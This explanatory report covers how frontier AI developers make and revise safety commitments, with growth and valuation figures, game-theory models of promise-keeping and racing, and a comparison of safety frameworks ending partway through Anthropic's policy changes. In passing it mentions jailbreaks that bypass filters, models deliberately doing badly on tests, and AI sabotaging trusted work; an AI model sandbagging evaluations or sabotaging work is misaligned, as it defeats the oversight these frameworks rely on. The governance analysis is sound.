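# How AI companies keep safety commitments while growing fast, and how to judge whether they do

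## What AI companies have promised and how fast they have grown

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). These companies train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. The model's abilities emerge from that training rather than being programmed one by one, and unwanted abilities emerge along with wanted ones. A model that is good at writing software, for example, will probably also be good at breaking into it, and the developer has to test the model to find out how good. Since 2023 these companies have promised to do that testing, to add protections when the results look dangerous, and in some cases to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a few hundred employees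 in 2023 and have since reached valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A company growing that fast can lose a lot of money by keeping a promise to wait.

### Three kinds of promise

The earliest promises were voluntary pledges to governments. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test models before release with help from outside experts, share what they learned about risks, report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best available that summer, and did not name a level of danger at which the companies would stop. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into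 force.

They did so, in general terms, ten months later. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all five of the developers above and firms from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below the intolerable level. As written, this is a much stronger promise than the one from 2023, but each company decides for itself what is intolerable, and neither pledge included a penalty for breaking it.

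The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Some already had one. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Meta followed in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. A framework specifies details that a joint pledge leaves open, such as which tests to run and who inside the company decides. The company can also rewrite it later. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline of the first half of 2026, reports that the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model and later released it, and filed to sell shares to the public.

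Legal duties are the newest kind of commitment. Under the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California statute, developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and the authorities can seek fines from those that do not. The kinds overlap a good deal. Testing before release, for example, began as a line in the 2023 pledge. The companies' frameworks then added thresholds and procedures, and the law now requires some of it, so skipping one test could in principle break a pledge, a policy and a law at once. In practice, the kinds differ in who can punish a breach and who can change the promise, since a company can amend its own framework but not a statute.

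### How a promise works: the case of a biological weapon

Suppose a developer worries that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards are required. The threshold might be that the model gives substantial help to someone with an undergraduate biology degree who is trying to produce a known pathogen. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of misuse, theft or harmful behaviour. Here, the safeguards might be a filter that blocks questions about growing or modifying dangerous viruses, and tighter security around the model's weights, since a thief who had them could run the model without the filter. The developer makes an if-then commitment when it promises to apply these safeguards if the model reaches the threshold.

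Next, to test the model, specialists write questions about laboratory work that textbooks don't answer, or volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task, half of them with the model and half with only the internet. If the volunteers with the model do much better, the company has reason to think the model has crossed the threshold. If the filter isn't ready by then, a pause clause would require the company to stop training or release until the required safeguards are in place.

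Outsiders learn about all this mainly from two documents. When a company releases a particular model, it publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It also periodically publishes a risk report, in which it estimates the overall risk from its models and explains its reasoning. In the example, a reader would look in the system card for the results of the volunteer trial, and in the risk report for the company's judgement on whether its safeguards together keep the danger of a biological attack acceptably low.

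Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "substantial" help, such as whether a volunteer finishing a plan slightly faster with the model is enough. Usually the company decides, and it also designed the test and stands to earn money from the release.

### How fast the companies have grown

The best figures are for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before listing on the stock market in November 2026. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, thirteen times that of the same period in 2025, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Large customers account for much of this. Tully (2026), in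 *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 businesses paying at a rate of more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a customer asks a model a huge number of questions to train another model on the answers.

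OpenAI is smaller by this measure, though it was growing at about the same rate in the third quarter. Its revenue reached $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic grew by about 47% over the same three months, down from more than 140% in the second quarter. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion is only approximate. OpenAI is still private, and its figure comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. More recently, its growth seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier,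 and reported that revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

Staff numbers have grown very fast, though more slowly than revenue. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports 300 employees at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI at what must have been the end of 2023; Anthropic had started that year with 85. Anthropic had about 940 employees by the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if none of the 940 had left, more than four in five of its staff had been there for less than 21 months. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to 30 September 2026.

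The largest sums are for computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes. It has agreed to spend far more in future. Tully added up seven contracts in the October filing, with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and got $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A week later the company disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, ABC News reported. The two totals may not cover the same things, so the difference doesn't necessarily come from new deals signed that week.

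At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would need about thirteen years to take in $895 billion. Of that amount, $70 billion is due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a full year's revenue at that rate. The company can also draw on its cash and similar holdings, which Tully put at $122 billion and Fried at more than $134 billion. Payments under its SpaceX deal, one of the biggest, may reach $3.1 billion a month, Fried found, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

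Investors' valuations of Anthropic also rose steeply up to its first day of trading. The private valuations below come from Sacra, an investor-research site, and Fortune (2026). The valuations after the listing come from *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Sacra |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Sacra |
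| February 2026 | $380 billion | Sacra |
| June 2026 | $965 billion | Fortune |
| 19 November 2026, close of first day's trading | about $1.76 trillion | Nolan |
| Late November 2026 | closer to $1 trillion | Nolan |

Anthropic's initial public offering, or first sale of shares to the public, was the largest ever. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

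The last two rows of the table may not be comparable. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses nearly the same closing price but gives a valuation about a quarter lower than the table's $1.76 trillion. The most likely explanation is that the two valuations count different sets of shares, since $1.3 trillion implies about 13.4 billion shares and $1.76 trillion implies about 18 billion. If the late-November figure uses the smaller count, the fall after the first day was considerably smaller than it appears in the table.

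OpenAI was completing a funding round in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times. The other three developers are harder to measure because each is part of a larger company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and Meta's AI work is part of Meta, and both companies' accounts mostly cover advertising. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX then raised about $75 billion when it listed in June and ended its first day valued at $2.1 trillion, according to ABC News, though much of that value comes from rockets and satellites. Because of the merger, Anthropic now rents computing power from the owner of a direct competitor.

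Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so public investors can't outvote them. The directors' duty to balance these interests doesn't specify what the company must do when a model crosses a particular threshold.

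Growth of this kind could make safety promises harder to keep in several ways. A company with $17 billion of revenue a quarter may have more to lose by holding a product back than it did at $1.4 billion, particularly when it owes fixed payments for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. More products and more frequent releases mean more to test. Most of the staff will have joined after the company made its early promises, and may know them only from documents. The company also relies on more suppliers, some of which are also its investors, competitors and sales channels. Fried found that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A listed company also has outside shareholders, who may care more about the next quarter's results than about a threshold in a policy document. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of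 the shares in its offering for the public, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

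## Why a promise holds or fails when breaking it pays

A company can make a safety promise in good faith and later find that it would do better to break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account, which was about governments. One of its examples is a flood plain where everyone would be better off if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't pay for dams or levees there. But once there are houses, building the levees makes sense. People expect this, so they build the houses, and then the government builds the levees.

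Everyone in this example is honest and thinks ahead. The government wants what its citizens want, and at each step it chooses what is best from then on. But the announcement was meant to influence where people built. Once they have built, it no longer can, so a government that reconsiders then leaves this benefit out of its calculation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains the two economists' Nobel prize, treats today's and tomorrow's policymakers as separate players in a game, each of whom has to guess what the next will do.

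A pause clause has the same structure. The company gets much of the benefit early, for example when researchers who worry about AI take jobs there because of the promise. The burden comes later, after those researchers have joined, when a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards aren't ready and a rival is about to release. Unlike the government in the example, AI companies also have interests that differ from the public's. The company collects the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a bad one would fall on other people.

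A company may also change a commitment for good reasons, such as learning that it drew a threshold in the wrong place or that a safeguard does nothing. Outsiders will struggle to tell such a revision from one the company made because the promise had become expensive, since both are likely to happen as a model approaches the threshold. The company can partly address this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rule. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for this, because a rule can depend on facts that everyone can observe.

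### The condition for keeping a promise

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that one of the legal privileges of a corporation is the right to be sued. This right is useful because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't take to court. Where the law won't enforce an agreement, Schelling argued, the prospect of future deals often keeps the parties honest. This works if those deals are worth more to them than cheating now.

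For a company that cares only about money, the condition for keeping a promise is

p × L ≥ G

where G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, L is what it loses if others catch it, and p is the probability that they do.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a model without a promised safeguard would earn a company an extra 10, and that getting caught would cost it 30. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected loss is 6, which is less than 10, so the promise fails. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 15 and the promise holds. The company breaks even when the chance is one in three.

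Now suppose the company grows until the same breach would earn it 100. If it still loses only 30 when caught, even certain detection won't make the breach unprofitable. At a detection chance of 0.5, the loss would have to rise to 200 to cancel the gain. But if the loss also grows tenfold, to 300, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough again. Growth therefore undermines a promise only when the penalty grows more slowly than the gain from breaking it.

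Growth of this size is realistic, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. But the gain from breaking any one promise is only the revenue the company would lose by keeping it. Some penalties also grow with the company. Customers who leave after a scandal take more revenue with them, and a fine proportional to turnover rises, though a fine fixed in dollars doesn't. Growth could make breaches easier or harder to detect, since a larger company has more employees who might report one but also more products and releases for outsiders to track.

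A company can't lose more than it has, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. Suppose a company is worth 300, and a release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does 10,000 of damage. The expected damage to society is 100, but the company's expected loss is only 3, so a gain of 10 would make the release profitable.

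The people who run companies care about things other than money. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case they don't find plausible, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-seeking can make them more so. In the example with a detection chance of 0.2, leaders who would give up 5 just to avoid breaking their word would keep the promise, since 6 plus 5 is more than the gain of 10. When the gain is 100, the extra 5 makes almost no difference.

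### What a rival changes

Once the company has a competitor, keeping a promise may mean falling behind, and how far behind depends on what the competitor does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

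When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which adds an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

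Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

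Every team in the model wants to avoid a disaster and knows exactly how its own choices affect the chance of one. Even so, five teams with full enmity cause a disaster at least 80% of the time. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more to the outcome than skimping on precautions.

Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that being slightly less careful could decide the race. This is a problem for people who favour transparency, because competitors can learn from system cards how capable a company's models are. However, teams in the model have no way to show each other how careful they are being, or to agree to be more careful, so the result isn't an argument against letting rivals check each other's safeguards. Armstrong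 and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement would need.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and the lead changes. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because a company that cuts corners this time can expect its rivals to do the same next time. But if AI progress became fast enough, competition could start to resemble a single race.

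Askell and colleagues ask when two companies would both choose to be careful. By cooperating they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies can go on competing in every other way. There are four possible results for a company: a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other doesn't, c if it cuts corners while the other cooperates, and d if both cut corners. If t is the probability it assigns to the other cooperating, it should cooperate when

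t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10, b is 0, c is 12 and d is 4. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both do it and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would get if both cooperated. Trust doesn't help, since even a company certain that its rival would cooperate would prefer 12 to 10. Now suppose that customers or courts take 3 away from any company that cuts corners, so that c falls to 9 and d to 1. A company should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to. The penalty alone wouldn't be enough to keep a company careful, but it makes trust matter.

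The same inequality is also easier to satisfy if companies gain more from mutual caution, lose less by being the only careful one, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or expect a worse outcome from a race in which everyone cuts corners. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small advantage can then change who is in front.

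"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) also considers why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety in the same way, even though they too gain from getting to market early. The explanation it finds most plausible is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. It suggests that these pressures were weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. There was also very little law specific to AI in 2019, but the EU and California have since passed some.

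In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with the right values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of what people can) before OpenAI did. In the model above, keeping this promise would reduce the number of teams by one. But the promise would apply just when OpenAI had the most to lose by giving up, and its wording leaves plenty of room to argue about whether a rival has the right values.

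### Four ways to make a promise credible

The simplest way to strengthen a promise is to word it so that others can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. "We take biological risks seriously" doesn't meet that definition, but "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on this test until an outside firm has tried to break its filter" comes much closer. Checkable wording raises p in the first inequality, because a breach that nobody can recognise as one is very unlikely to have consequences for the company.

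Often the thing that matters can't be observed. Schelling advised basing the bargain on something that can be, even if it's somewhat arbitrary, as firms do when they pay salespeople for sales because they can't measure effort. But a company can then keep the promise as written without achieving its purpose, for instance by training a model to do badly on one particular test.

Schelling also argued that when harm builds up gradually, threatening one drastic response at a critical point is unwise, because the point may be too hard to define and the response too painful to carry out. A series of small responses is more believable. He was writing about threats, but the argument applies to capability thresholds because a pause clause is in effect a company's threat against itself. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reported that the thresholds it had set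 in advance turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Schelling's argument would favour adding a modest safeguard with each step up in capability over relying on one large pause.

A second approach is to make the rule hard to reverse. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years, so that politicians couldn't adjust them to suit the moment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central-bank reforms of the 1990s to this line of research. An AI company could likewise announce any weakening of its framework a year ahead, or require the consent of people who don't profit from the model's release. But mistakes also become hard to fix. This is probably a bigger problem in AI than in monetary policy, since a rule from two years ago may concern tests that every current model passes. Kydland and Prescott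 allowed for faster changes in emergencies, but then someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

Companies can also send costly signals, which are acts that show a company's intentions because a company without those intentions would not pay for them. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to any company, and that letting in outside inspectors costs 3 if its safeguards work and 8 if they don't. Only a company with working safeguards will let the inspectors in, so the public can infer from its decision that its safeguards work. If inspection cost 3 either way, both kinds of company would agree to it, and the public would learn nothing despite the expense.

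Real cases are often hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company is the only frontier developer to restrict sales of AI services to companies under Chinese control. This presumably costs it revenue. But a company that cared little about safety and wanted to please the US government might do the same, so the restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic would delay a dangerous model. Delaying a finished product is better evidence, provided that the company wouldn't have delayed it anyway because of bugs or a lack of computing power.

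The last device is enforcement by others, as with Schelling's right to be sued. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the US nuclear industry and the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and one possible reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Brundage and colleagues recommend several ways of finding problems, including outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, and shared records of incidents. They add that verification alone would not be enough, partly because outsiders can't verify every important claim. An auditor who can only publish a report makes a broken promise more likely to be detected, but whether the company then faces consequences depends on customers, courts or regulators.

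Whether a promise holds also depends on who enforces it. Schelling noticed that a commitment to a third party loses its force if that party is open to renegotiation. A government that wants its own country's companies to stay ahead, or a large customer waiting for the new model, may be quite willing to release a developer from its commitment.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and describes Anthropic's aim of getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the mechanism. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned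 down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei thinks people underestimate these "market-like forces" because they are decentralised. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he thinks a company that isn't in front can still do so to some extent.

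Recruits who prefer careful employers seem to change the cooperation inequality by making it less of a disadvantage to be the only careful company and less rewarding to exploit one. But recruits and journalists can only reward what they can see. They can easily find out whether a company has published a safety framework, but it is much harder to find out whether it runs the framework's tests properly, so they are likely to influence the visible parts of safety most.

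Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own hiring. The best public evidence concerns the frameworks. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, but that the wider consensus about risks it had hoped for mostly hadn't developed, and that governments had moved slowly. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies were under the same regulatory pressure. The dates partly support both accounts. OpenAI's framework came before the Seoul pledge, but Meta and xAI published theirs only when the pledge fell due, so the pledge is the more likely cause for those two.

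A more basic objection is that Anthropic can't lead the race without speeding it up, because staying in front means building some of the most capable models in the world, and each one gives its rivals a reason to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if each team thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader is less careful the smaller its lead. But the model gives every team the same motives, so it can't represent a company that cares more about safety than its rivals, as Anthropic says it does. If Anthropic took the lead from a more reckless company without adding to the number of serious competitors, the risk might fall.

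Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here", since being ahead also accelerates the field. He replies that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the overall strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that if Anthropic didn't build the technology, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would get it first.

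The sacrifices, if they were real, are evidence that Anthropic is sincere. They don't show that it has slowed the race or made it safer overall, since a sincere company can still speed everyone up, and nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. It's also unclear how much caution has cost the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), business customers were still paying it premium prices in July despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. That supports Amodei's claim that a careful company can succeed commercially, but it also suggests that the restrictions were less of a sacrifice than they might appear.

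Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The strategy depends heavily on this assumption. If even careful developers face a large risk of disaster, speeding up the field does more harm, and better practices at each company do less to make up for it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei no longer relies only on the race to the top. He also wants legislation that would require audits and limit how fast companies improve their models, which would move some enforcement outside the industry. Karpf reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's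 chief executive, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September proposal. If they meant it, each company has more reason to expect the others to cooperate. But a favourable response doesn't commit a company to anything, so one that planned to keep racing could have responded the same way.

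## Writing a safety policy and changing it later

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so each chooses how demanding its promises are and how easily it can get out of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, xAI replaced its draft that August, and Google DeepMind published a third version that September.

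### Which risks to cover

All five developers cover biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. Its other two thresholds are for AI that could sabotage work people trust it with and AI that automates research. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also set thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has none, although the company has a separate usage policy for other kinds of misuse.

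OpenAI's 2025 framework set a threshold only for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. So a danger that nobody can yet measure gets no threshold, however serious it is. OpenAI put several of those dangers on a separate list for research, including models deliberately doing badly on tests. Companies also disagree about which risks need thresholds. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

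### How to measure a threshold

For biological weapons, the five companies drew the line in these places:

| Company and version | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic keeps its existing filters, access controls and security, or better ones |
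| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | An approved safety case before general release |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model uniquely enables someone to carry out a catastrophic attack | Development stops |
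| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | The model doesn't qualify for release |

(A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.)

Any claim that a model "helps" needs a baseline. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous model still counts as dangerous after rivals have released similar ones. Meta's threshold instead required that a model "uniquely" enable an attack, so Meta could release a model without crossing the threshold if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack. Meta's framework had the harshest consequence in the table, but its threshold gets harder to reach as the industry advances.

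xAI measured what the model does, while the other companies tried to measure what it could do. This has a real advantage, since anyone with the questions can check the result. But a model that refuses nearly all of the test questions may still answer them when a user disguises them. xAI also set a limit on dishonesty, under which a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. That is a clear number, but a very lenient one.

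Anthropic has moved away from numerical criteria. In Version 3.4 of its policy, it says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it gathers evidence and makes a case for whether the model has passed. This approach can account for things a fixed test would miss, but outsiders will find it much harder to show that the company was wrong.

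### Which safeguards, and who decides

Anthropic's policy has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and the company does not promise to do this alone.

For known weapons, Anthropic's list of its own plans nearly matches its list of recommendations for the industry. It will maintain its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, vetting for users who are exempt from the filters, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). For new weapons, its plans fall well short of its recommendations. Anthropic plans to apply protections of the same strength to more kinds of use and to send recommendations to policymakers. For the industry,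 it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat, with security at roughly level 4 of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both lists, which makes the shortfall easy to see. But a company can keep every promise on its own list and still run a risk it considers too high.

OpenAI defined two levels of model capability. A model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, because someone could steal or misuse a sufficiently dangerous model before it was released.

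At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risk. At OpenAI, a group of staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind and Meta also leave the decision to internal councils or senior executives. Anthropic's trustees come closest to having an outside veto, but only when the decision depends heavily on the argument about rivals' models.

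### The exits

Nearly every framework has some provision for rivals that take less care. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

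Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made the public acknowledgement. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could probably justify quite a large relaxation. If every developer had this clause, the least careful one would determine how far all the others could relax, with each only a little stricter than the one before.

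Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a broader exception. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and wrote that it might not adopt them unless others did too.

Before 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had an exit of this kind in a footnote. It allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case to the US government for regulation.

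### Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company defined the nearer levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, to fill in when it knew more.

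After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic loosened many of the rules around that commitment.

The largest of these revisions was Version 2.0, in October 2024. After reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four places where it hadn't followed the policy to the letter. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it hadn't designed the tests in one area to leave the required safety margin. The new version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. Its reasons for the changes were also sensible. The shorter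 interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing well, and nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Still, Anthropic had missed requirements and then relaxed them, and an observer would expect the same from a company that found its rules inconvenient.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who try to steal a model. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a model stolen by one of the few employees who might manage it. That may well be right, but the change came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time, which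 is when the old wording would have first applied.

The best evidence that the policy worked is that Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though it couldn't establish whether the model had crossed the biological threshold. Anthropic says the policy also pushed it to build better filters, because staff had to treat them as a requirement for launching a model.

### What replaced it

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite that dropped the pause clause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible responses. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

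An appendix on competitors still contains some promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and they cover two situations.

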